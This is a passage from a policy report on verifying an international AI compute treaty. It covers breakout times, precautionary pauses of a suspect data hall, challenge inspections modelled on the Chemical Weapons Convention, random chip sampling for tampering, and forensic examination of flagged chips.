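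But the IAEA's goals cover only detection, which takes about an hour at the example site. An AI treaty has to fit the investigation, the decision and the response into the same period. Interpreting the evidence may also take longer than in a nuclear case, because a cloud company may train models every day, while a power company has no ordinary reason to make plutonium metal. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, the speaker observes that companies do most AI development and that a more powerful model is both more useful and more dangerous.

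Conversion times also stay much the same for decades, because they depend on chemistry and metalworking, whereas breakout times for AI keep falling. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two countries stop advancing frontier AI while their computing power continues to double every six months. One country starts six months behind. If it cheats at the beginning, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it cheats after a year of compliance, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7.

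The time available for a response is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. A rule that violations must be detected within a year would be adequate at the start. But if the cheating began in month 12 and took ten months to discover, the leader would already have lost its lead.

Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario and measure how long one country takes to overtake another, not how long a run takes to cross a limit. In the model, being overtaken also counts as decisive, although in the same scenario the leader can restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level first. The trend is still a good reason to set deadlines as a share of the current breakout time and recalculate them every year.

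With the payoffs in Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovering a violation in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. However, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Governments might accept that risk in an agreement meant to preserve a balance of power, but they are unlikely to accept it in one meant to prevent human extinction.

### Stopping the clock

If the investigators can't finish within the breakout time, the parties can stop the clock with a precautionary pause. A partial pause covers only some of the chips, and its size depends on how long the investigation will take:

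chips that can stay on = operations left before the limit ÷ (speed × utilisation × length of investigation)

During a 30-day investigation, about 960 of the suspect chips could stay on if the run has only just begun, but only 480 if it might already be half finished. Since the starting date is usually unknown, switching off the whole hall is simpler and safer.

Slowing the chips down is a gentler option, and the draft treaty would let its technical body restrict their speed or the connections between them. Capping the hall at a tenth of its normal speed would extend the breakout time from 14.5 days to 145. Slow connections would make it hard to train new models but still let the chips run existing ones for customers. Unlike unplugging a server, which anyone can understand, these limits work only if the verifier trusts the mechanism that imposes them.

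Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort. It would be easy to carry out under a treaty that gathers chips into monitored buildings, because the operator could cut the power to all of them from a single point.

The verifier then has to confirm that the chips stay off. For a whole site, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking power use, taking into account any known backup generators, and possibly using thermal imaging. For selected servers, it suggests cameras or physical inspections.

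A power meter for the whole site would not be enough to confirm a partial pause. The site's 100,000 chips draw up to 70 megawatts at 700 watts each, so a 1% error in the reading could hide 1,000 working chips. The paused hall therefore needs its own sealed meter. Keeping unrelated computers out of the building also helps, and under the draft treaty, states should avoid mixing them with AI chips.

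A pause should also be easy to reverse. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists reversibility, political viability and preserving AI's benefits among the considerations in designing a worldwide halt, and these apply equally to pausing a single data hall. Before the power goes off, the operator should save every running job to sealed storage that neither side can open alone. Honest customers could then resume their work, and investigators would keep the contents of the chips' memory.

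### Who orders a pause and who pays for it

Someone has to be able to order a pause within hours. Besides the power-off rule described earlier, the draft treaty lets its technical body pause a declared training run that shows worrying capabilities. In urgent cases, the body's director-general can change the computing limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it.

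This last power is a good model for switching off a suspect hall, though it doesn't cover that itself. The director-general could order a pause of up to 72 hours whenever the evidence crosses an agreed threshold. Anything longer or wider would need the approval of several parties, as Baker and colleagues advise for enforcement in general. An accused state on the council might still veto an extension, but the other side would then know within three days that it was dealing with a refusal rather than a broken switch.

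The direct cost of a pause is the number of idle chips times the length of the pause in hours times the hourly rent per chip. Each dollar of hourly rent adds $48,000 a day for the hall and $2.4 million for the whole site. Rents vary widely with the chip and the contract. At an assumed $3 an hour, an idle day would cost $144,000 for the hall and $7.2 million for the site.

Purchase prices give a lower figure. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Spread over four years of use, that is $21 a day for each chip, or $43,000 a day for the hall. Neither estimate includes losses to customers whose work stops.

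Whether to compensate a state that turns out to be innocent is an open question. Paying for short pauses would be affordable. If 50 sites each had one false alarm a year, and each alarm stopped one hall for three days, the lost rent would come to about $22 million a year, while the chips at the example site alone would cost about $3 billion. A common fund could pay the compensation, except where the operator's negligence caused the alarm. It should pay slightly less than the full rent so that nobody can profit from provoking a pause.

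Private owners may have a separate claim against their own government. In discussing how chips would be moved into monitored buildings, Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it compensates the owner. American courts would have to decide whether a three-day pause counts as taking property.

### How a rival could abuse pauses

A government could use false suspicions to slow a competitor down. Ten three-day shutdowns of the whole site in a year would cut its computing time by 8%, a loss worth $216 million at the assumed rent. The government could also time a single pause for the week before a product launch, or for a military crisis in which the other side relied on the chips.

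Pausing only a small part of a site limits the damage. Ten three-day pauses of a single hall would reduce the site's yearly computing by less than 0.2%. A treaty could allow such pauses based on an alarm alone, but require independent evidence, such as unexplained power use, before shutting down a whole site. It could also cap the number of pauses, just as the draft treaty limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

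As another safeguard, an AI treaty could allow only its technical secretariat to request a pause. The Iran deal had a similar rule. *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, explains that only the IAEA could start the access procedure, so a government that wanted an inspection had to persuade the agency first. The drawback is that the secretariat might be too cautious when a rival's intelligence is right.

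A state that insists on a pause against the secretariat's advice could be required to switch off the same share of its own chips for the same period. Matching the number of chips instead would put a much smaller burden on a country that has ten times as many. A government with a serious suspicion would probably accept idling 2% of its chips for three days, but one that only wanted to harass a competitor would gain little.

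### Slower breakouts or faster checks

Some authors would rather make breakout so slow that pauses are rarely necessary. *AI Breakout Time* proposes keeping every developer at least two to three years away from AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The proposed margin is this wide because the estimates are so uncertain that a planned three years might really be one. The plan would destroy the weights of some leading models, including GPT-6, and limit how many chips anyone can hold.

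Destroying weights would add less time than that. According to the essay itself, models with publicly available weights are only six to eight months behind the best private ones, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. Most of the extra time would have to come from limits on chips and research.

Splitting up the chips would have a larger effect on breakout time. A group could have no more than 79 of the example chips if it is to need a full year to reach 10^24 operations. The example site would have to be split into more than 1,200 groups, with connections between them too slow for joint training. Each group could still run existing models that fit within it. Research into training across slow connections could undermine this measure, so the draft treaty bans that research.

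Scher and colleagues considered going further by eliminating existing chips and the industry that makes them. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They decided this was not clearly worth losing the benefits of AI, because they think states can track chips and verify their use. Their draft instead lets the council cap chip production so that no state can stockpile enough chips for a rapid breakout.

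The opposite approach is to keep the chips running and speed up the checks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside staff at AI companies and data centers, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. Each American nuclear power station already has two resident government inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten also favor reliable checks on running chips where possible, because permitted work can then continue and governments are more likely to accept the treaty.

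Resident inspectors would save a lot of time. The draft treaty suggests that visiting teams should be able to reach any large group of chips from an international airport within 12 hours, but the example site could finish a forbidden run in seven hours if it used all its chips. With inspectors already inside, the main delay would be the technical work. The re-run of 100 job samples described earlier takes 12.5 hours on a trusted cluster. That is quick enough for a run confined to the silent hall, but if the suspicion extends to the whole site, the chips have to be switched off before the re-run starts.

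## Carrying out a challenge inspection at a data center

Logs, power readings and re-run jobs may not resolve an alarm, especially if the prover withholds some of them, so the verifier may want its own people to inspect the chips in person. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a named place, requested by one party that suspects another. Nobody has carried one out at a data center under a treaty, so the evidence comes from the text of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, the debate over its use, and published AI proposals.

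Several of those proposals borrow from the convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let states request challenge inspections of facilities they suspect of exceeding limits on computing. Scher and colleagues modeled Article X of their draft treaty on the convention's procedure but changed who decides whether an inspection goes ahead.

### From request to report

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research group, says this right complements routine inspections, which cover only declared plants.

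Only a member state can request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The request goes to the director-general and executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention. It must identify the site and the suspected breach, and give the information behind the suspicion. In October 2025, the director-general reminded the council that OPCW staff cannot start an investigation themselves (OPCW, 2025).

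The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The council has 41 members, so blocking a request takes 31 votes. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calculates that 11 supportive members are enough to save a request. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, nine other supporters are enough, because blocking still takes 31 votes and only 39 members can vote.

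The rest of the timetable is in Part X of the Verification Annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The director-general acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receiving it |
| The inspected state receives notice | At least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival in the country |
| The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
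| The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
| The state brings the team to the site | 36 hours after arrival |
| Talks about the perimeter end | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| The team gets access inside the requested perimeter | 108 hours after arrival |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more |
| The team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to its office |
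| The team submits its final report | 30 days after the inspection |

Of the 108 hours, 36 are for getting to the site and 72 are for negotiating the perimeter, the line around the area under inspection. An inspection that used all the time allowed would end eight days after the team landed. Practice inspections suggest that the perimeter is among the hardest things to agree on, according to Greengarden. The inspected state can propose a different perimeter as long as it contains the whole requested area, but that perimeter can be much larger, which leaves inspectors with more buildings to search.

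Declared plants have a faster procedure. The state has 24 hours to bring the team to the perimeter, and for most types of plant the briefing before access can last at most three hours, for a total of 27. This is the better model for a registered data center because negotiators can agree on its perimeter years before any alarm. If the silent hall kept running, it could complete 31% of a forbidden run in 108 hours, but only 8% in 27. Even if the hall is already switched off, a shorter wait gives the operator less time to replace hardware.

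### Why no state has asked for one

As far as public records show, no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997. Greengarden was still calling for the "first ever" request in 2020. The OPCW keeps a team ready to conduct one. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) traces this duty to a request from the members' first review conference.

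Members have used gentler or more public methods instead. In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop using tear gas in Ukraine after an OPCW laboratory confirmed its use, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Russia, which accuses Ukraine of using toxic substances, chose a gentler procedure and asked the OPCW to send experts to Russia on a technical assistance visit, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026).

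The best-known missed opportunity for an inspection was in Syria. On April 7, 2018, a chemical attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research center near Damascus. Paul Walker of Green Cross International asked why governments whose intelligence was good enough to choose targets had not requested an inspection. Greengarden agrees and adds that OPCW teams had visited Barzah twice and reported nothing inconsistent with the convention. But Syria had delayed the first visit, so it had more than five weeks to hide any evidence.

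One reason governments hold back from requesting inspections, according to Greengarden, is that a request may expose intelligence sources. In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding thousands of tons of chemical agent but never requested an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control expert, suspected that the United States wanted to protect its sources. Greengarden argues that this mattered less in Syria because victims had posted thousands of videos. It should also be less of a problem under an AI treaty, at least at registered sites, because the alarm comes from equipment that both sides already know about.

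The accused state may also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. Greengarden suggests that several states make the original request together, and expects the council to block a baseless retaliatory request. Neither remedy would help much in a treaty between two rivals, which may have no other states to join the request and no neutral council.

Another fear is that inspectors will find nothing and the suspect will claim innocence. Greengarden correctly replies that the convention does not limit repeat inspections. But a second request after a clean result would be harder to justify, and at a data center the evidence might be gone by then.

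Members also disagree about whether they must consult first. China, Iran and Russia have held that a state must exhaust all other procedures before requesting an inspection. The European Union points out that under the convention states "should, whenever possible" try consultation, and that negotiators chose this wording over an earlier "shall". The EU has the better reading of the text. The draft AI treaty could cause the same argument, because Article XI mentions challenge inspections as a step after clarification fails, while Article X lets parties request one and doesn't mention clarification.

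Finally, the lack of use may sustain itself. Tucker warned that the longer the procedure went unused, the more politically charged a request would become and the more proof people would expect. With no cases to study, nobody can say which explanation matters most. But an AI treaty could avoid the problem of disuse by requiring a few inspections a year at randomly chosen sites. An inspection after an alarm would then follow a procedure both sides had practiced.

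### Managed access among the racks

Under managed access, the two sides negotiate what inspectors may see, but the inspected state still has to answer the question of whether it is complying. Part X lists seven measures that a state may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to a data center.

| Measure in Part X | At a data center |
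|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Acceptable if the operator first seals copies of job schedules, repair records and purchase orders |
| Covering sensitive displays, stores and equipment | Acceptable for screens that show customers' names, but not for racks, where inspectors need to see serial numbers, seals and cables |
| Covering computers and electronic systems | Hides what the inspectors came to examine |
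| Logging off computers and turning off data displays | Locking a screen is harmless, but ending a job can erase a chip's memory |
| Testing samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals | Works well as a test that reports only whether a job broke the rule |
| Letting inspectors choose some of the buildings or rooms at random | Works very well for racks, servers and chips |
| Admitting only individual inspectors to some areas, in exceptional cases | Could work for a military hall, though one person can check fewer chips |

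Inspectors at a chemical plant mainly want to know about tanks, pipes and residues, so covering a control screen may hide little that they need. In a data center, they are there to inspect the computers. If the operator could cover the racks and log off every machine, inspectors could confirm little more than the presence of racks.

Part X lets a state give less than full access, but the state must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. A look from the doorway can show that a room contains no chemical reactor, but it is almost useless for chips, because a rack training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. The alternative to access at a data center therefore usually has to be a test.

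Random selection works better at a data center than at a chemical plant. Buildings at a chemical plant differ, so an inspector who visits three of ten learns little about the other seven. In a hall of 2,000 nearly identical accelerators, a random sample provides good evidence about all of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspectors to randomly chosen chips and racks, where they would check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. This would protect trade secrets, because inspectors would not need to examine the computing work itself.

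### A workable visit to the silent hall

The following plan combines Part X with AI proposals. It assumes that the hall is under a precautionary pause and that the treaty has a chip registry.

1. *Freeze the inventory.* When notice arrives, the operator stops all repairs and deliveries, and the secretariat locks its copy of the registry. Cameras watch the racks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends aiming cameras at the chips, to catch anyone removing, adding or modifying them.
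2. *Watch the exits.* Inspectors check vehicles, people and network connections leaving the hall.
3. *Match identities.* Inspectors count the hall's 250 servers and compare all 2,000 serial numbers with the registry.
4. *Check seals and cabling.* They look for broken seals and trace every cable that leaves the hall. One unrecorded fiber could connect the chips to a hidden storage room and let data bypass the network monitors.
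5. *Choose chips at random.* The two sides draw the sample together, after the freeze.
6. *Run agreed tests.* On an isolated network, each chosen chip signs a fresh random number with its private key, since anyone can copy a printed serial number. Inspectors compare its firmware with the approved version and run two short jobs, one permitted and one forbidden, to see whether the verdicts are right.
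7. *Take out only agreed results.* Both sides sign a list of the tests and their outcomes. The inspectors' devices and storage stay behind, and any chip that fails goes under seal for laboratory examination.

The second step has to go further than the convention does. Part X lets inspectors search vehicles leaving the site, but exempts private cars and people. That exemption is reasonable for chemical weapons plants, but someone could carry evidence out of a data center on a drive in a pocket. The draft AI treaty lets officials inspect people as well as vehicles during the 24 hours before access. Neither text covers data leaving by cable, which is the fastest way out. The operator should disconnect the hall from outside networks when it receives notice, except for links that the monitors need.

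In the fifth step, neither side should control the random numbers, because an operator who could predict the sample would fix those chips first. A coin-flip protocol prevents this by having each side pick a secret number and publish its hash, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the number but matches no other number. Both sides then reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes and combine them to select the chips. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

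*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the right standard for treaty hardware is tamper evidence, as with the IAEA's safeguards. The plan doesn't require tamper-proof chips. A determined state may be able to defeat the equipment, as long as inspectors can see afterward that someone has interfered with it.

Even a perfect hardware inspection shows only the chips' present condition. If the operator stopped the reports, trained a model and then deleted it, every chip could still pass. Inspectors therefore need records from before the alarm. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a way to keep them without exposing the data. Network taps hash everything entering or leaving the data center. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. After an alarm, the verifier can pick hashes and require the operator to send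 the matching data to a secure facility for checking. An operator who has deleted or altered the data cannot produce a match.

The taps sit between the data center and the outside world, so they don't directly detect a secret run whose results never leave. They do make it hard to send the results out through the monitored cables, which gives inspectors another reason to look for unrecorded cables.

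### How many chips to examine

Suppose the operator has altered 40 of the hall's 2,000 chips so that they always report compliance. The chance that the first chip inspectors pick is unaltered is 1,960 in 2,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 1,959 in 1,999, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of missing all 40:

chance of missing every altered chip = (1,960 ÷ 2,000) × (1,959 ÷ 1,999) × … , with one fraction for each chip examined

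After 143 chips, the result falls just below 5%, so inspectors who examine that many have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a simpler formula for checking data records, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of false records and k is the number checked. For chips, it gives 149, which is slightly too many because the formula assumes the same chip can be picked twice.

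| Altered chips in the hall | Chips to examine for a 95% chance of finding one | Time the altered chips would need for a forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29 | 5 months |
| 40 | 143 | 2 years |
| 10 | 517 | 8 years |
| 4 | 1,054 | 20 years |
| 1 | 1,900 | 79 years |

The last column suggests how thorough inspectors need to be. To find a single altered chip, they would have to examine nearly the whole hall, though one chip poses almost no threat on its own. Forty altered chips would need two years, so a sample of 143 is a sensible minimum if inspections or other checks recur at least yearly.

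The sample size depends mainly on the share of altered chips. If 2% of the chips at the 100,000-chip site were altered, inspectors would need to examine 149. If the operator had altered 40 chips and scattered them across the site, inspectors would need to examine about 7,200.

A random sample of chips also works wherever the operator put the altered ones, whether they are spread across 40 servers or packed into five. The drawback is that inspectors would have to open about 112 of the hall's 250 servers to reach the 143 chips. If each chip took ten minutes and four teams worked without a break, the sample would take six hours. Examining all 2,000 chips would take 83 hours, just inside the convention's limit of 84.

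These figures assume that the test always recognizes an altered chip. If it recognizes only 80% of them, the chance of success with 143 chips falls to about 91%, and inspectors need roughly 180 chips to get back to 95%. They should also examine the 12 chips that reported a breach, whether or not the draw selects them.

If inspectors found no altered chips, large-scale chip tampering would be unlikely, but this would not prove that the operator had complied with the treaty in that hall. The verifier would still have to compare the stored records with the operator's declarations.

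### Who can stop the visit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows faster access than the convention but makes it harder to get approval.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty, Article X |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it | Needs consensus in the council |
| Role of accuser and accused | Neither takes part in the decision | No rule excludes them |
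| Access | Within 108 hours of arrival, or about 27 at most declared plants | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Yearly limit | None, but states must avoid abuse | 20 in each party's territory |
| Inspectors | No nationals of the accuser or the accused | People whom both have approved |
| Time on site | 84 hours | Not specified |

Under the consensus rule, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. If the council expands, every new member could also block inspections of its allies. The rule allows an inspection only when both powers want it, for instance at a suspected secret site in a third country.

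The veto is less serious at registered data centers, because the draft allows resident inspectors there and the verifier may not need a challenge inspection to enter the silent hall. It is most harmful when one power suspects the other of running an undeclared site, which no routine inspector visits. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese intelligence services to investigate in parallel, but those services can't use satellites or spies to test a chip.

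Copying the convention's voting rule would not fix this, because if the United States accused China and neither could vote, a two-member council would have nobody left to decide. A better solution is to take the decision away from the council. If the director-general found that a request met an agreed standard of evidence, the inspection would go ahead automatically.

The limit of 20 visits a year would protect states from harassment. Twenty visits should be enough if logs and re-run jobs settle most alarms first. Drafters would have to stop a state's allies from using up its quota with friendly requests. They could do this by reserving most of the visits for requests from the rival power or the secretariat.

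The choice of inspectors could also cause delay. Under the draft, the accused has to approve each member of the team, and it might reject people until the evidence was gone. The draft reduces this risk by having the technical body keep lists of approved inspectors. The treaty should add that once an inspector is on the list, the accused can no longer reject them for any visit.

### Access that reassures also exposes

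*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a state may refuse inspectors even when it has kept the treaty. Monitoring under an arms control deal must reveal enough to make cheating likely to be caught, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a large military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements. For example, a visit that confirms a base has no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

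Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. In the simplest case, where the first state admits no inspectors, a deal can hold only if the likely loss from cheating is at least as large as the likely gain. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, in which case everyone learns of it, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt. S is the surplus from the deal, which the cheater would lose. G is the gain from being newly armed rather than caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt.

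Suppose λ is 10%, τ is 20%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 0.5. The left side is 2.8 and the right side is 3.5, so cheating is the better option and there is no deal. If inspectors raised τ to 50% and nothing else changed, the left side would rise to 5.5 and the deal could hold. But the monitoring state might also learn from the visits how to win a war easily, and then it may prefer attacking to keeping the deal. If the first state expects this, it won't let the inspectors in.

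Coe and Vaynman find this tradeoff in three settings that together account for almost 40% of global arming in the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, most US-Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Agreements with inspections were possible in the rare cases where governments thought inspectors would reveal little beyond compliance.

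The argument applies strongly to data centers, where inspectors would learn where the power and cooling enter the building, how many chips stand idle and perhaps which agencies use them. Daley adds that better AI analysis improves detection but also lets a rival infer more from the same access. For example, a photograph of cabling that was of little use to an inspector in 2020 might now help reveal how a cluster works.

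The model omits false alarms, which make the problem worse because a state that complies with the treaty may still have to admit foreign inspectors. Such a state would reveal less if fewer false alarms led to inspections.

Supporters of automated checks reply that computers can check compliance without revealing secrets. Baker and colleagues think AI has unique potential for verification that is both secure and confidential, because software can test a model without showing it to anyone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a further safeguard: the operator can watch every bit that goes to the verifier and confirm that it is only a hash. The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, and a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

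This works well for the contents of the chips but less well for the building around them. Much of the technology is also unfinished. For features built into chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. And states turn to challenge inspections precisely when the automated checks have raised an alarm or stopped working.

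The most promising compromise is for inspectors to check only the equipment that monitors the computing. They would see racks, seals and cables, but no models or data. The draft treaty would let sensitive facilities rely more on automated methods and admit foreign inspectors less often. That would make the treaty easier for military agencies to accept, but leave the verifier with the fewest alternatives at the sites where a secret project would be most worrying. If the monitoring fails at such a site and the state won't accept inspectors, the chips should stay off.

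## Examining a flagged chip without exposing the model

An inspection of the silent hall could end with a few servers under seal and the main question unresolved. The 12 chips that reported a breach occupy at least two servers, since each server holds eight chips. The verifier wants to know what those chips did in the hour before they reported, and the prover wants to be certain that nobody copies its model during the examination.

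No state has examined another's AI chips under a treaty. The methods come from AI verification proposals and from laboratory work on computer memory and chip imaging. The closest precedent is in nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design.

### What a flagged server holds

These entries are inferences from how AI hardware works.

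| Item | Why it is secret | What it could show | Survives a power cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights in memory | They are nearly the whole product | Which model the chip was running | No |
| Gradients in memory | They reveal how the owner trains | That the chip was training | No |
| Customer or training data | Private or commercially valuable | What the job was for | Only on disks |
| Signing key | A thief could forge verdicts | That the chip is the registered one | Yes |
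| Logs | They name customers and projects | Job times, software versions and errors | Yes |
| Firmware | The manufacturer's trade secret | Unapproved changes | Yes |
| Seals, solder and casing | Little to hide | Physical tampering | Yes |

The best evidence is in the chip's memory. During training, the chip computes gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight. Inference, which means running a finished model, doesn't need them. If the operator declared only inference, gradients in memory would be strong evidence that the declaration was false.

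The model's weights are in the same memory as the evidence of what the chip was doing. Wiping that memory protects the model but may destroy the only proof that could incriminate or clear the operator. An innocent operator can easily lose this evidence by accident. If the engineers at the example site cut the power while looking for a fault, they erased the memory that could have supported their account.

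A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring a server to pause its job and save its memory whenever one of its chips reports a breach, before anyone switches it off. The saved copy needs protection from both sides, because the verifier might steal the model and the prover might alter the evidence.

### The order of an examination

Each step in the table should come before any later step that could destroy what it needs.

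| Step | What it can show | Maturity | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint sealing and chain of custody | Whether anyone has opened the server since the sealing | Routine in nuclear inspections | The type of hardware |
| Commitment to the memory contents | Whether the saved copy has changed | Standard cryptography, but reading the memory honestly is hard | Almost nothing |
| Copy encrypted with both sides' keys | Nothing until both sides agree to open it | Standard cryptography | Everything, if one side gets both keys |
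| Wipe with proof of erasure | That almost no old data remains in memory | Prototype | The memory's size and speed |
| Firmware comparison | Whether the firmware is the approved version | Common, but weak against a hostile manufacturer | The manufacturer's code, if inspectors copy it |
| Non-destructive imaging | Added parts and reworked solder | Routine for circuit boards, experimental for transistors | Parts of the chip's design |
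| Destructive analysis of a sample | Changes to the circuits | Established for older chips | The chip's design in detail |

Both sides attach their own seals to the server, photograph them and sign a record whenever the server moves. The record does not show what happened before the sealing, so cameras should cover the flagged servers from the moment of the alarm.

The operator then commits to the saved memory by publishing a hash. It uses a hash tree, because checking a single hash of the whole memory would require revealing all of it. The operator divides the memory into small blocks, hashes each block, then hashes those hashes in pairs until one remains. The operator can later reveal a single block, along with the few hashes that connect it to the top. If each of a server's eight chips has 80 gigabytes of memory and each block is four kilobytes, there are about 156 million blocks, but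 the connecting hashes for any one of them take up less than a kilobyte. The operator should add random data to each block before hashing it. Otherwise, a verifier could hash a model it already has and see whether the results match.

A commitment proves only that the copy hasn't changed since the operator committed to it. Software on the suspect server has to read the memory, and the operator could rig that software to output something else. The sooner the commitment follows the alarm, the less time the operator has to prepare a convincing fake.

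The prover encrypts the copied data with its own key, and the verifier encrypts the result with a second key, so neither side can open the copy alone. The copy should stay on the prover's premises, because the verifier might be able to break the encryption years later. The prover could still block the examination by withholding its key, and the treaty should treat that as a refusal to cooperate.

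### Proving that the memory is empty

Once the copy is safe, the server can be wiped and sent to a laboratory without the model. The verifier then needs proof that the wipe worked. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes Amodo's experiments with a method called proof of secure erasure. The server fills its memory with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting value that the verifier supplies. The verifier then requests numbers from unpredictable locations in memory and sets a short deadline for each answer. A server that answers correctly and on time must have stored the numbers, and if they fill the memory, there is no room for a model.

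The deadline has to be too short for the server to recalculate a number it has thrown away. samdorey assumes a deadline of one millisecond and a measured speed of 40.9 million hashes a second:

hashes a cheat can compute before the deadline = 40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900

Each number used in the test takes at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild, so a prover that cheated by rebuilding them would answer too late. The margin is a factor of only 1.6, though, and a prover whose hardware was secretly twice as fast might pass with a model still in memory. The verifier can widen the margin by demanding more hashes per number, but the wipe then takes longer.

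Amodo first ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, and erased more than 1,900 megabytes of its two gigabytes of memory. From later measurements on an H200 system, samdorey estimates that the method would take 43 minutes on one tray of the newer GB200 system, excluding its disks. An earlier version of the post left out part of the security requirement and had to be corrected, so these times may change again.

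Disks take much longer. Amodo's test drive needed about 95 minutes to write one terabyte, and a GB200 system with 15 terabytes could take over 24 hours. In an investigation, it would be easier to remove the disks and seal them separately, which would also preserve the logs.

The operator also has to wipe all connected memory at once, or it could preserve the data by moving it between devices. Inspectors should therefore disconnect the suspect server from its neighbors first. samdorey expects that less than a gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) would remain unwiped, because the server needs some software to run the test. That space could easily hold a stolen key or malicious code, though it is far too small for a one-terabyte model.

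### Looking inside the chip

Baker and colleagues warn that when a chip reports its own firmware, malicious firmware might hide its own changes. If the firmware is stored on a separate chip, inspectors can read it directly with their own equipment. Manufacturers also build some firmware permanently into the processor, and checking that may require a microscope.

Inspectors also need a trustworthy copy for comparison, and they can't rely on the manufacturer to supply it if they don't trust the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides simulate a compliant start-up on a secure machine and record the result. A match would show that the chip has the agreed firmware, but if a bug in that firmware caused the 12 reports, the chip would still pass this test.

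Ordinary X-rays can reveal an extra component on a circuit board, but altered transistors are thousands of times smaller. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes three-dimensional images at four-nanometre resolution of a microchip, made without slicing the chip layer by layer. The institute used X-rays from the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

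This technique's published speed is 14,000 resolution elements a second. If each element is a cube four nanometres wide and the circuits are five micrometres deep, one square millimetre of chip would take nearly 180 years. An H100 has an area of more than 800 square millimetres. An inspector could use the method to check a tiny suspicious area, but would have to know where to look.

In destructive analysis, technicians remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) pairs it with random sampling. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the analysis by examining different layers of several identical chips at the same time, or by scanning only the part that holds the keys. Using a separate chip for each layer would be fastest, but a 100-layer design would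 use up 100 chips.

Even good images may not show what each part of a chip does. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes parts with different functions that looked the same in electron microscope images of chips with features down to 28 nanometres. Current accelerators have much finer features.

A random sample also provides little information about the 12 flagged chips. The laboratory should receive some of them mixed with ordinary chips from the same hall, all unlabeled, so that knowing which chips were flagged doesn't bias the analysts. The rest of the flagged chips should stay intact for a second laboratory, because a destructive test can't be repeated on the same chip.

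### Rerunning the work

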